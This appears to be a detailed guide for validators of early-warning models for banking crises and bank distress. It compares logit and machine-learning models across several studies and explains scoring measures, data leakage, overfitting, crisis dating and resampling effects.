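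In the simulations, fixed thresholds did better on new data on average, but they were better in only slightly more than half of the individual comparisons, and most differences were not statistically significant. Sarlin and von Schweinitz claim "similar or better" performance in the 2021 journal version. The stronger argument for a fixed threshold is that the signal then changes only when estimated risk changes. But a fixed threshold needs a model whose probabilities are right on average, which validators would have to check separately.

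### Two scores that need no μ

Many studies avoid choosing μ by reporting the AUC, which is the area under the ROC curve. To draw the curve, an analyst lowers the threshold from its highest value to its lowest and plots the share of pre-crisis quarters caught against the false-alarm rate. The AUC equals the chance that the model ranks a random pre-crisis quarter above a random calm one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014), the BIS describes it as an average over all possible preferences, which is attractive because the costs and benefits of macroprudential policy are hard to measure.

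The AUC averages a model's performance over all false-alarm rates, including rates such as 70 percent, at which no committee would use the model. A model can therefore have a high AUC partly because it does well at those rates. Some researchers compute a partial AUC instead, which covers only the relevant part of the curve. The AUC also depends only on how the model ranks its estimates. If a coding error divided every probability by ten, the AUC would not change, but a committee with a 10 percent threshold would hardly ever see a signal.

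The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a crisis followed and 0 if not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 80 percent has a squared gap of 0.04 if a crisis follows and 0.64 if none does.

The Brier score's weakness is that calm quarters dominate the average. In the 1,000-quarter illustration, a model that always gave a 10 percent probability would score 0.09, which looks excellent, although the model could not distinguish one quarter from another.

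The score also changes with the number of crises in the test period. Beutel and colleagues scored their logit model on the data used to fit it and then in a recursive out-of-sample test, which makes each forecast using only the data available at the time.

| Logit with ten indicators | Same data as used for fitting | Recursive test, 2005–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis quarters / all scored quarters | 171 / 1,780 | 60 / 301 |
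| Relative usefulness (μ = 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Brier score | 0.073 | 0.125 |
| Brier score of a flat forecast at the period's average | 0.087 | 0.160 |

The logit did better in the harder test on usefulness and AUC but much worse on the Brier score. The last row, which follows from the counts, shows why. Pre-crisis quarters were twice as common after mid-2005, so any forecast would have had larger squared errors. Relative to the flat forecast, the logit did slightly better in the harder test. Validators should never compare Brier scores from two periods without such a baseline.

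### Why even a perfect model makes mistakes

Even a forecaster who knows the true probability of a crisis in every quarter can miss crises and raise false alarms. Beutel and colleagues work through a simple case in which the true risk is 80 percent in half of the quarters and 20 percent in the other half, and the warning threshold is 50 percent. Out of 1,000 quarters, the forecaster flags the 500 riskier ones. Crises follow 400 of these, and the other 100 are false alarms. Crises also follow 100 of the 500 safer quarters. The forecaster therefore misses 100 of 500 pre-crisis quarters and raises false alarms in 100 of 500 calm ones. Both error rates are 20 percent, so usefulness is 1 − 0.20/0.5 = 0.60. The AUC is 0.80.

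Nobody can beat these scores except by luck, because the remaining errors come from chance. The best achievable score for real crises is unknown, because it depends on how much the true risk varies between quarters. Beutel and colleagues cite a theoretical model of credit booms by Boissay, Collard and Smets, in which warnings based on the true probabilities still miss about a third of crises.

A near-perfect score is therefore a warning sign, most likely of overfitting, which means that the model has learned chance patterns in past data. Several of the machine-learning models that Beutel and colleagues tested scored close to 1 on the data used to fit them and then did badly on later quarters. Cross-validation, which hides random parts of the data in turn and predicts them from the rest, can also inflate a score. A model predicting the spring of 2006, for example, may have been trained on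 data from the winter before and the summer after.

A model can also score highly because it is tested on an easy prediction, such as a crisis that is only months away. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, found that the debt service ratio predicts extremely well in the last four quarters before a crisis and less well further ahead. If a buffer takes a year to build, supervisors need the earlier warning, so validators should ask for separate scores for each forecast horizon.

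A score may also leave out the hard cases. Beutel and colleagues rescored their recursive test using only quarters in which the estimated probability was clearly above or below the threshold, given its margin of error. Usefulness rose from 0.61 to 0.80 and false alarms fell from 35 to 5, but the new score covered only 139 of the 301 quarters. They suggest that officials investigate the remaining quarters further, which is sensible as long as anyone who quotes the 0.80 also says that the model gave no clear answer more than half the time.

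### Who should choose μ?

In principle μ follows from costs. Drehmann and Juselius describe a policymaker who can impose a capital buffer at a cost c. A crisis costs K, the buffer removes a share e of that cost, and a crisis has probability p. The policymaker should lower the threshold until the slope of the ROC curve, which is the gain in crises caught per extra point of false alarms, has fallen to

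((1 − p) / p) × c / (e × K − c)

Minimising L(μ) gives a slope of (1 − μ)/μ, and combining the two expressions gives μ. Suppose p is 10 percent and c is 1. If a crisis costs 20 and the buffer removes a quarter of that, μ is about 0.31, and false alarms matter more than missed crises. If a crisis costs 60 and the buffer removes half, μ is about 0.76. Both sets of figures are invented, but real estimates are hardly firmer. Drehmann and Juselius report that plausible values produce a "surprisingly wide" range of preferences, including those of policymakers who care almost entirely about one error, so they use the AUC instead.

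Sarlin and von Schweinitz say that the policymaker should set μ in advance. They are right, because μ is a judgement about whom to expose to which harm, and a modeller has no mandate to make it. In practice, researchers and staff tend to choose it themselves. Beutel and colleagues use 0.5 as the standard choice and try 0.6 as a check; the higher value lowers usefulness for every method. The BIS states in its 2018 note that policymakers' preferences "are not known", and assumes that they want to catch at least two thirds of crises and, subject to that, the lowest ratio of false alarms to correct warnings.

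International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff use a machine-learning system to assess the vulnerability of member countries. *How to Assess Country Risk* (Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) explains that staff chose the models for sudden outflows of capital and pressure on exchange rates mainly by adding the share of missed crises to the share of false alarms. That sum is in effect the loss at μ = 0.5. According to Central Banking's *Bar should be lowered for early warnings on currency crises*, IMF economist Fabio Comelli has argued for accepting more false alarms in order to catch more currency crises.

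Few committee members could name their μ, but they could probably say how many quarters of false alarm they would accept to avoid one quarter of missed warning. Staff can convert that answer into both μ and a threshold. Until the committee answers, a validator can report usefulness at several values of μ, choosing a new threshold for each, so that members can see whether their answer would change which model looks best.

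## Does machine learning predict banking crises better than a simple model?

The answer depends on the test. Machine learning usually beats a logit model in cross-validation, where a model can learn from later years. In recursive tests, where a model can learn only from earlier data, the results conflict. Beutel and colleagues found the logit much better. Bluwstein and colleagues found most machine-learning models slightly better, by margins that could be due to chance. *Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015) and *A machine learning approach to rank the determinants of banking crises* (Casabianca, Catalano and colleagues, 2022) found machine learning clearly better, but their models appear to have learned from crisis dates that nobody knew at the time of the forecast.

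| | Countries | Crises | Recursive test | Result of that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues | 15 | 22 | 2005–2016 | Logit ahead of four machine-learning models |
| Bluwstein and colleagues | 17 | 49 | 1946–2016 | Four of five machine-learning models ahead of the logit, no significant differences |
| Holopainen and Sarlin | 15 | 15 | From 2005 | Five machine-learning models ahead of the logit |
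| Casabianca and colleagues | 100 | 142 | 2006–2017 | One machine-learning model ahead of the logit |

This evidence gives a central bank little reason to replace a working logit with machine learning, though the bank could still learn something from running both. The data in all four studies end between 2014 and 2017, so the 2008 crisis strongly influences every result.

### A test that the logit won

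Beutel and colleagues compared the logit with a decision tree, a random forest, k-nearest neighbours and a support vector machine. K-nearest neighbours finds the past quarters whose indicators were most like today's and estimates the risk as the share of those quarters that came before a crisis. A support vector machine separates pre-crisis quarters from calm ones with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side, and the boundary can curve to fit the data.

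Each model first used ten indicators, including the credit gap, house prices and the current account, and then smaller groups of them. The table shows relative usefulness, with equal weight on missed crises and false alarms.

| | Ten indicators, same data as used for fitting | Ten indicators, recursive test | Three credit and asset-price indicators, recursive test | Three external indicators, recursive test |
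|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

With ten indicators, the random forest classified past quarters almost perfectly but did no better than a fixed rule on later ones, with a score of −0.003. The logit fitted the past data much less closely but flagged 45 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters in the recursive test. The 90 percent confidence band for the score is 0.48 to 0.73 for the logit and −0.13 to 0.12 for the random forest, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

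Adding indicators improved the logit's predictions but worsened those of the other four models. A logit needs only one more weight for each new indicator. With k-nearest neighbours, two quarters that look alike on three indicators may differ widely on ten, and the amount of data the method needs grows exponentially with the number of indicators. When the researchers used only four general economic indicators, such as growth and inflation, every model did worse than the fixed rule.

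Careless tuning is also an unlikely explanation. Machine-learning models have settings that researchers choose before fitting, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour model. Beutel and colleagues chose them by an elaborate search that used only data from before mid-2005. For the random forest with all ten indicators, the search selected a setting that made nine of the ten available for each question in each tree. Trees built from nearly the same list tend to resemble one another, and averaging similar trees removes few of their errors. The researchers suspect that sufficiently different trees are hard to grow from economic data, in which neighbouring quarters and countries look so alike.

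The logit with ten indicators remained the most useful model each time the comparison was repeated, whether with more weight on missed crises, growth rates instead of deviations from trend, the 1970s left out, or a different list of crises. However, k-nearest neighbours did better than the logit in one of the smaller comparisons.

The test's weak point is that it covers only nine crises. Eight of them began around 2008, and these account for 52 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters. The test therefore shows which model, trained on 13 earlier crises, would have best predicted one international episode. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that another method or a larger dataset might favour machine learning.

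### A test that machine learning won

Bluwstein and colleagues had more crises to study because their annual data go back to 1870. They removed the world wars, the later years of the Great Depression, crises and their aftermath, and years with missing data, which left 1,249 of the original 2,499 country-years. Of these, 95 came one or two years before a crisis, and they cover 49 separate crises.

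The study's best model was extremely randomised trees, a relative of the random forest that randomly draws the cutoffs at which its trees split the data, so that the trees differ more from one another. In cross-validation, with each model's threshold set to catch 80 percent of pre-crisis years, the logit raised a false alarm in 31 percent of calm years and the extremely randomised trees in 18 percent.

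With 1,154 calm years, those rates amount to about 360 false alarms for the logit and 210 for the trees. Each model would have caught 76 pre-crisis years, so about 18 percent of the logit's signals would have been right, against 27 percent of the trees'. That is a large improvement for a committee deciding whether to act, but almost three in four of the trees' signals would still have been wrong. Some of the false alarms came more than two years before a real crisis, too early to count as correct.

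The same researchers also ran a recursive test, in which they trained the models for each year from 1946 to 2016 on data ending two years earlier. The table shows the AUC for both kinds of test.

| AUC | Cross-validation, 1870–2016 | Recursive test, 1946–2016 | Of which 1946–2003 | Of which 2004–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.748 | 0.870 |
| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.846 |
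| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.700 | 0.911 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.872 |
| Logit | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| Decision tree | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.727 | 0.867 |

In the recursive test, the extremely randomised trees lost half of their lead over the logit, and the neural network performed best. From 2004 onwards, the trees and the logit performed equally well. Bluwstein and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the models in any of the three periods, though they conclude that most of the machine-learning models forecast better, and the averages do point that way. With so few crises, a real advantage could easily fail to reach significance, and chance could produce a similar advantage in the averages.

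In one robustness check, they replaced total lending with separate figures for households and businesses, which are missing for about four fifths of the years before the Second World War. This left a mostly post-war sample with only 52 pre-crisis years. On this sample, the extremely randomised trees, the random forest and the logit all had an AUC of 0.83, even with the original indicators. Machine learning's lead in cross-validation therefore seems to depend partly on the older data, and a central bank that trains a model only on recent decades should not count on it.

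### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Crises tend to strike many countries at once. In 15 of the 17 countries that Bluwstein and colleagues studied, the latest crisis began in 2008. If an analyst holds out random country-years for testing, a model can be tested on Sweden in 2007 after training on the outcome of a nearly identical case, Denmark in 2007.

The researchers measured this effect by cross-validating the extremely randomised trees in four ways. When they assigned country-years to the hidden groups entirely at random, the AUC was 0.91. Keeping the two years before the same crisis together reduced it to 0.87, and their main results use this version. Keeping all countries' figures for the same year together gave 0.88. When they applied both rules, the AUC fell to 0.77.

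Most of that fall came from the 2008 crisis. Global credit growth mattered far more before 2008 than before any earlier crisis, so a model trained without data from 2006 and 2007 could not learn how important it was. A central bank will have the same problem if its next crisis has a new cause.

Bluwstein and colleagues defend cross-validation by arguing that recursive tests contain so few crises that they barely distinguish good models from bad ones. They add that recursive tests cannot evaluate a model trained on data from the 2008 crisis, because the data contain very few crises since then. Beutel and colleagues reply, in effect, that cross-validation favours complex models that fit closely, because its scores tend to resemble scores on the data used for fitting. They prefer a test with few crises to one that is biased towards a particular kind of model.

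The bias does not explain all of the lead that Bluwstein and colleagues found. With both rules in force, the extremely randomised trees still beat the logit by at least 0.04. This is the best evidence for machine learning in the four studies, because the models could not learn the outcome from another country's data for the same year. They could still learn from later crises, for example by using 2008 to predict 1991.

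Strict cross-validation trains the model on nearly every known crisis, as a central bank fitting a model today would. In a recursive test, the model predicts a period newer than all of its training data, as the bank's model will also have to do. A bank could reasonably require a machine-learning model to beat a logit in both tests before replacing the logit. The extremely randomised trees beat the logit in strict cross-validation and roughly tied with it in the recursive test, while the four models that Beutel and colleagues tested lost to it in the recursive test.

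The logit in these comparisons was also basic, with a fixed weight for each indicator. An analyst can add terms that let the effect of credit growth rise faster at high levels, or depend on interest rates. Bluwstein and colleagues point out that choosing the right terms is difficult and that adding many makes a logit unstable. A validator could still add the one or two strongest patterns the machine-learning model found and check whether the logit then predicts as well as that model. This check needs data that were not used to find the patterns.

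### Three other comparisons

Alessi and Detken also reported that their random forest predicted better than a logit. According to Beutel and colleagues, the forest had an AUC of 0.94 in cross-validation, against 0.84 for one logit and 0.93 for another. The 0.01 difference from the better logit is small, and Alessi and Detken did not compare the two methods in a recursive test.

Holopainen and Sarlin compared 12 methods, using 14 indicators for 15 European Union countries. They put a weight of 0.8 on missed crises and used the usefulness formula that accounts for the rarity of crises, so their scores are not comparable with those of Beutel and colleagues. In cross-validation, k-nearest neighbours had a usefulness of 93 percent and the logit 54 percent. In the recursive test, k-nearest neighbours had a usefulness of 78 percent and raised four false alarms, while the logit had a usefulness of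 48 percent and raised 91. Combining the output of several methods did better still, by a statistically significant margin.

Beutel and colleagues think the training data explain most of the disagreement. Holopainen and Sarlin's full dataset contains 93 pre-crisis quarters, 91 of which fall within the recursive test, so the first models in that test had almost no earlier crises to learn from. In the Bundesbank study, nearly 60 percent of the pre-crisis quarters were available for the first forecast.

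The labels in that recursive test are a more serious problem. To forecast late 2006, Holopainen and Sarlin trained each model on all earlier quarters, including those in 2006, with the correct labels. The model could therefore learn that a country had been in a pre-crisis window that summer, although the crisis did not begin until 2008. Their version of k-nearest neighbours used only the two most similar quarters, and in most cases one of those was probably the same country's previous quarter.

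The test deliberately includes the recent labels. Dropping them would have forced it to start much later, and an indicator that signalled only the crises of 2008 would have looked useless. But a forecaster in 2006 would not have had those labels.

In a version of the test without the recent labels, average usefulness fell from 46 to 32 percent, although one indicator also had to be dropped. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and the machine-learning models lost slightly less usefulness than the traditional ones. The hindsight in the labels therefore inflated the scores but does not explain why machine learning came out ahead. The shortage of earlier crises remains, so the test is a poor guide to how well any model learns from history.

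Casabianca and colleagues had the widest dataset, covering 33 advanced and 67 emerging economies from 1970 to 2017. They used AdaBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another, each time giving more weight to the cases earlier trees got wrong. In their recursive test, AdaBoost beat the logit in both groups of countries, and the logit did barely better than chance.

They suggest that their result differs from that of Beutel and colleagues because they used annual data, left out the years after each crisis, included global indicators such as the US ten-year interest rate, covered more countries and used a method that Beutel and colleagues had not tried. When they restricted their data to the 15 countries in the Bundesbank study, AdaBoost still performed better.

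The logit that AdaBoost beat in Casabianca and colleagues' study may have been unusually weak. Their main model has no house prices, share prices or investment. The ten-indicator logit in the Bundesbank study had a usefulness of 0.61 over almost the same years.

Their test also includes few pre-crisis years, 36 for the advanced economies and only ten for the emerging ones, where the estimated probabilities fitted poorly. They treated two scores as different if the middle halves of 100 simulated results did not overlap, a much easier standard to meet than the 90 percent bands in the Bundesbank study.

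Casabianca and colleagues attribute the model's correct warnings in 2006 and 2007 to information from 2005 that had by then entered the training data. But they count the three years before a crisis as pre-crisis, so the label for 2005 depended on whether a crisis would begin by 2008. They do not describe withholding that label from the training data. If they did not withhold it, the model was trained on information that no official had in 2006.

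In their last estimates, the estimated probabilities for the advanced economies rose in 2017 to near the level of 2011 and 2012, which the researchers took as a possible sign of growing fragility. The three-year window for that forecast closed in 2020, so a validator can now run a cleaner test by scoring it against events that were not in the model's data.

### Overfitting and repeated tuning

Overfitting is the most likely reason why the random forest's score in the Bundesbank study fell from 0.99 to zero. A validator can check for overfitting by comparing a model's score on the fitting data with its score in a recursive test, and then refitting the model as each new quarter of data arrives to see how much it changes. Beutel and colleagues refitted their logit this way. Its weight on the credit gap was about 0.53, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the refits, even though the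 data from the 2008 crisis arrived in that period. Some of the machine-learning models changed sharply when the researchers dropped the first ten years of data. If adding or removing one quarter or one decade of data can overturn a model's estimate for a country, the model is probably overfitted.

Tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true AUC of 0.80, and chance moves each measured score up or down by about 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.86 on average. A developer who reports that figure in good faith will still overstate the model's true AUC by about 0.06.

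Holopainen and Sarlin used ten-fold cross-validation both to choose their models' settings and to score the models, which risks overstating performance. Beutel and colleagues cite work by Neunhoeffer and Sternberg on predicting civil wars, where the same practice had led researchers to seriously overrate machine learning. Bluwstein and colleagues avoided the problem in cross-validation by choosing the settings using only the data in each training set. In their recursive test, however, they tried two ways of balancing the training data, repeating pre-crisis years or leaving out calm ones, and reported the better result for each model.

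A validator should ask for a list of every model version the developers tried, including abandoned indicators and transformations. The final score should come from data that nobody consulted while making those choices. If there are too few crises to set any aside, the validator can at least repeat the whole search within each training period and report the average score rather than the best.

### Neighbouring years and shared indicators

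The same economic boom appears in the data for successive quarters and several countries. A validator should check that the developers kept whole crises and whole years together when they split the data, and should count separate crises as well as pre-crisis observations.

An indicator that has the same value for every country in a given year can also reveal which observations precede a crisis. Bluwstein and colleagues wanted a measure of global credit growth, and the obvious choice was the average across all countries in each year, but a flexible model can use that average to identify the year. For example, it can associate the exact 2007 average with an approaching crisis, because most countries were about to have one.

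To show how strong the effect is, the researchers shuffled the global figures between years, which made them meaningless, but kept them identical for all countries within a year. Extremely randomised trees using only one such indicator still had an AUC of 0.82, the same as the logit with all 12 genuine indicators. The researchers solved the problem by giving each country the average of all the *other* countries, which differs slightly from one country to the next. Used alone, the corrected indicator for global credit had an AUC of only 0.58, and the one for the global gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had an AUC of only 0.62.

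Any validator can repeat the shuffling test by replacing a global indicator with meaningless numbers. If the model still scores well, the data were split incorrectly into training and test sets. Casabianca and colleagues rely on two indicators that are the same for every country, the US interest rate and world growth. But their recursive test predicts a whole year at a time, so the model cannot use these indicators to recognise the year it is predicting.

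### Data and labels from the future

Statistical offices publish figures late and then revise them. Holopainen and Sarlin allowed for the delay by using accounting figures that were two quarters old and market figures that were one quarter old. They could not allow for revisions, because data providers usually supply only the latest version of each series. Their models' data for 2006, for example, therefore included revisions that officials did not have that year.

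The best way to check how data revisions affect a model's signals is to rerun it on the figures as they stood at the time, which requires saved copies. If nobody kept them, a validator can estimate how large past revisions were, randomly change the most recent figures by similar amounts, and count how many signals switch on or off. A flexible model, such as a tree-based one, probably needs this check more than a logit does, because a small change in one indicator can move a case to a different branch of a tree.

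Future data can also enter when analysts prepare the indicators. Beutel and colleagues compute trends using only past data, except in the first ten years of the credit and property series, where there is too little history and the calculation also uses later figures from those ten years. This does no harm in a test that starts in 2005, but in cross-validation, where those early years may be held out, it would give the model a little information about what came next. Trimming extreme values or rescaling an indicator by its average has the same effect if the analyst calculates the limits or the average from the whole sample.

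For each forecast in the backtest, a validator should ask the developers for the latest quarter in the training data and the date when that quarter's label could first have been known. If that date falls after the forecast date, the backtest is invalid for that forecast, whatever the reason for including the label.

### Which years count as calm

In the years after a crisis, credit shrinks, growth is weak and banks are repairing their balance sheets. Labeling these years as calm trains the model to treat a slump as normal. It may also raise the model's score, because a slump looks so unlike a boom that the model can easily classify it as safe, and each such year counts as a correct prediction of no crisis.

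The four studies leave out different periods around a crisis. Bluwstein and colleagues leave out the year of the crisis and the next four, Casabianca and colleagues leave out the next three, and Holopainen and Sarlin leave out the next two. Beutel and colleagues leave out only the crisis itself, which Casabianca and colleagues give as one possible reason for their different result. The difference in excluded periods may be smaller than it looks, because Beutel and colleagues use long crisis periods, such as 1987 to 1995 for Denmark, and argue that these already cover the aftermath.

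Leaving years out can also remove a crisis from the test. When two crises come close together, Casabianca and colleagues classify the overlapping years as the aftermath of the first, not the run-up to the second. The United States therefore has no pre-crisis years between its crises of 1984 and 1988, and the test can't show whether a model would have predicted the second one. In actual use, officials will run the model every quarter, including quarters like those the researchers removed.

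A validator should therefore score the model with the years after a crisis included, with them excluded, and on those years alone. If the model beats the logit only when those years are included and labelled as calm, its advantage lies in recognising slumps, which officials can do without it. The documentation should also state when the committee should ignore the model, and for how long after a crisis.

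### Whose list of crises

Whether a signal counts as correct depends on the list of crises used, and the lists differ on important cases. Bluwstein and colleagues count a crisis in Germany in 2008, which they attribute to German banks' exposure to risks abroad. Beutel and colleagues count German crises in 1974 and 2001 but none in 2008, because they include only crises with at least some domestic cause. A signal for Germany in 2006 would therefore be a correct warning in the first study and a false alarm in the second.

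A model's measured accuracy also depends on how crises are dated. Bluwstein and colleagues date Japan's crisis to 1997, and their best model missed it in cross-validation. The model's high estimates of crisis risk in the late 1980s and early 1990s count as false alarms. Other well-known lists date the start of the crisis to 1992, which would make many of those estimates good early warnings.

Changing the list of crises affected the Bundesbank results more than any other check Beutel and colleagues tried. They replaced their European list with the one Laeven and Valencia compiled at the International Monetary Fund. Most models did worse, though some improved. With the new list, the test period ended in 2012 and 68 percent of its quarters fell in a pre-crisis window, so a permanent alarm would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The ten-indicator logit remained the most useful model,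 but by Brier score every method did best with the three credit and asset-price indicators alone.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a banking crisis, as well as about individual dates. Casabianca and colleagues explain that some compilers look for losses and large government interventions, others rely on historical accounts of bank runs and rescues, and a newer approach uses collapses in bank share prices. A list based on interventions can miss a crisis that the authorities handled quietly, while historical accounts can lead compilers to include one that did little damage.

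A validator should score the model on at least two lists of crises compiled by different methods, then rescore it with each starting date moved a year earlier and a year later. The report to the committee should name the disputed crises and give the result for each, because with 20 or 30 crises in the data, two or three doubtful ones can decide which model ranks first.

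## How well do models of individual banks and of markets perform?

The evidence for machine learning is stronger for individual banks and markets than for whole countries. A random forest outperformed a logit in two studies of European banks, and it outperformed a simple benchmark in two of the three markets in a BIS study. But the margins are often small, and in a 2026 study of the US stock market a random forest did worse than a logit. Researchers also got much of their extra data by predicting events milder than bank failure, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would predict a failure.

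### Why there is more to learn from

Beutel and colleagues used data on 22 banking crises over more than 45 years. *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe* (Malikkidou and Strohbach, 2025) covers 455 cases of distress among large European banks in less than seven years. Stress events are even more frequent in markets. *Algorithmic Monitoring* (Schmitt, 2026) includes 38 months of stock-market stress in its test period alone.

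The forecasts also have shorter horizons. Lang and colleagues explain that macroprudential policy needs a long horizon, while a bank's own supervisor is concerned with nearer-term risks. They try to predict a bank's distress one to eight quarters ahead, and Schmitt predicts stress one month ahead. A short horizon lets staff check each forecast soon after they make it.

These counts overstate the evidence, however, because a bank that stays weak for six quarters supplies six of the 455 cases, and banks in one country share the same economy. Actual failures remain rare among European banks. In *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, Suss and Treitel (2019) tried to list British failures since 2001, including rescues, distressed mergers and emergency injections of capital, and found only 21. Their study, like the European one, therefore predicts a milder condition. This gives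 a model more cases to learn from, but those cases are less closely related to collapse.

### Three models of bank distress

Lang and colleagues at the European Central Bank added a penalty for complexity to the logit. Their model minimises the lack of fit to past data, as an ordinary logit does, plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer indicators in the model. They chose the λ with the highest usefulness in cross-validation, which gave a model with 11 risk drivers. As an example of how to define bank distress, they cited Betz and colleagues, who counted outright failures, state aid and forced mergers.

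They report that the model signals well both on the data used to fit it and in a recursive test. They use the version of the usefulness score that accounts for how rare distress is. The cross-validation deserves a validator's attention because it does not keep a bank's neighbouring quarters together, which may make λ too small and the model too complex. The recursive test would at least expose that error.

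Suss and Treitel built their model at the Bank of England from confidential data. Between 2006 and 2012, British supervisors gave each bank an overall risk score on a ten-step scale, and the researchers counted a score of eight or more as distress. The data contain 3,181 observations of 170 banks and building societies over 26 quarters. The model uses 31 indicators, each lagged by four quarters, including each bank's capital in excess of its own confidential requirement.

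Their test is the most careful of the three. They hold out a fifth of the quarters and a fifth of the banks, train each model on the rest, and test it only on the held-out banks in the held-out quarters, so no bank or quarter appears in both the training and test data. They repeat this for every combination of bank group and quarter group, and for ten random divisions into groups, which gives 250 results per model. The table shows the error rates at two thresholds. Boosting is the family of methods that includes AdaBoost.

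| | Missed distress, 50% threshold | False alarms, 50% threshold | Missed distress, 25% threshold | False alarms, 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 16.7% | 33.6% | 2.2% | 73.0% |
| Boosting | 17.2% | 34.3% | 6.1% | 61.8% |
| Logit | 20.0% | 33.2% | 6.7% | 55.5% |
| Support vector machine | 21.9% | 30.5% | 8.8% | 52.1% |

Supervisors had rated 57 percent of the observations as distressed. Out of 100 typical banks, the forest at the 50 percent threshold would catch 47 of the 57 distressed ones and the logit 45, and each model would raise about 14 false alarms. The forest's gain is real but small. At the 25 percent threshold, the forest misses almost no distressed banks but flags nearly three quarters of the sound ones, which is close to what a supervisor would get by flagging every bank.

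Hiding whole quarters still leaves some links between training and test data. If the third quarter of 2008 is hidden, the model can still learn from the second and fourth, and the national figures among its indicators change slowly. Suss and Treitel therefore also tested the models by training them on eight quarters and predicting the next four. Every model did worse. The forest still came first, but its lead over boosting was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the decline to the smaller training sets and to a difference of 18 percentage points in the share of distressed banks between training and test data.

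Malikkidou and Strohbach work at the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common rules for bank supervision. They define a bank as distressed when it comes too close to any of three regulatory minimums:

- Its core capital ratio is less than 0.5 percentage points above everything that supervisors require and recommend.
- Its leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk, is less than 1 point above the 3 percent minimum.
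- Its liquidity coverage ratio, which compares liquid assets with a month of outflows under stress, is less than 25 points above the 100 percent minimum.

Each margin was set near the level that only 5 percent of observations fell below. The definition therefore identifies the weakest banks of 2017 to 2023, when European banks were mostly profitable and governments supported them through the pandemic. Data labeled this way include hardly any failures for a model to learn from.

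The researchers began with 7,058 candidate indicators, cut them to 33 using the training data alone, and dropped observations with gaps, which left 108 banks. All the indicators were at least four quarters old. One test used a random fifth of the observations up to mid-2022, the kind of split that Suss and Treitel warn against. The other used the period from July 2022 to September 2023, which the models had not seen.

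The forest had the highest AUC in both tests, at 0.90 in the random split (against 0.83 for the logit) and 0.93 in the later period (against 0.91). But the published rates imply that the later period contained only 14 cases of distress among 430 observations. The forest caught 12 of them with 46 false alarms, and the logit caught ten with 65. The two additional cases could both have come from a single bank. The reduction in false alarms is a better argument for the forest because it is based on more data.

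Combining models gave mixed results. In the British study, a regression on the six models' estimates raised the AUC by 1.7 percentage points over the forest and stayed ahead in the rolling test. In the EBA study, two similar combinations slightly beat the forest in the random split but caught only 11 and 10 of the 14 later cases. Malikkidou and Strohbach also tried a plain average of their four models and report a Brier score of 0.219 for it in the later period. That figure must be wrong if they averaged the models' probabilities, because the Brier score of the averaged probabilities cannot exceed the average of the models' Brier scores, which is 0.117 here.

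The annex has a similar problem. The researchers reran the study with a looser definition of distress and concluded that their findings held, but the annex's figures for the random split are identical to those in the main results. Anyone who wants to rely on this check should first ask for the correct table.

Neither the British nor the EBA study separately scores predictions for banks that have newly become weak. Weak banks tend to stay weak, so a model can score well by flagging banks that supervisors already know about. A validator should therefore rescore each model using only banks that were sound on the date of the forecast.

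### What resampling does to a probability

In the EBA's random test set, 67 of 380 observations were cases of distress. A model trained on data like these can be right most of the time by predicting that every bank is sound, so researchers often resample the training data to prevent this. Undersampling randomly removes sound observations until the two groups are equal in size. Oversampling repeats distressed observations. SMOTE creates artificial distressed cases that resemble the real ones. Malikkidou and Strohbach tried all three methods and chose undersampling for their main results. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

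| Random test set: 67 distressed, 313 sound | Logit, original data | Logit, undersampled | Forest, original data | Forest, undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress caught | 26 | 54 | 27 | 59 |
| False alarms | 11 | 84 | 8 | 63 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.107 | 0.178 | 0.080 | 0.143 |

Undersampling more than doubled the number of distressed banks that each model caught, because it raised all the predicted probabilities and so pushed more banks over the threshold. It did not improve either model's ability to tell weak banks from sound ones, as measured by the AUC, and it made the Brier scores worse. Assigning every bank the average risk of 17.6 percent would give a Brier score of 0.145 on this test. After undersampling, the forest scores barely better than that and the logit scores worse.

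The size of the distortion follows from the odds, meaning the chance of distress divided by the chance of no distress. If the researcher keeps only a fraction β of the sound observations, the odds in the training data rise by a factor of 1/β. To undo this, multiply the model's odds by β. For a model that reports a probability q, the corrected probability is

p = βq / (βq + 1 − q)

Balancing 67 distressed cases against 313 sound ones by dropping sound cases leaves about 21 percent of the sound ones. A reported risk of 50 percent then corresponds to a true risk of 17.6 percent, and a reported 80 percent to 46 percent. This conversion is exact only if the model's probabilities were accurate for the resampled data, which is a reasonable assumption for a logit but less so for a random forest.

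Resampling also implicitly sets how much missed cases count relative to false alarms. In the EBA study, signalling at a reported probability of 50 percent is the same as signalling at a true probability of 17.6 percent, which is the right threshold if one missed case is as bad as 4.7 false alarms. That 4.7 is the ratio of sound to distressed observations in the data, not a supervisor's choice. A supervisor could catch about as many weak banks by fitting the model to the original data and deliberately lowering the threshold, which would also keep the probabilities usable.

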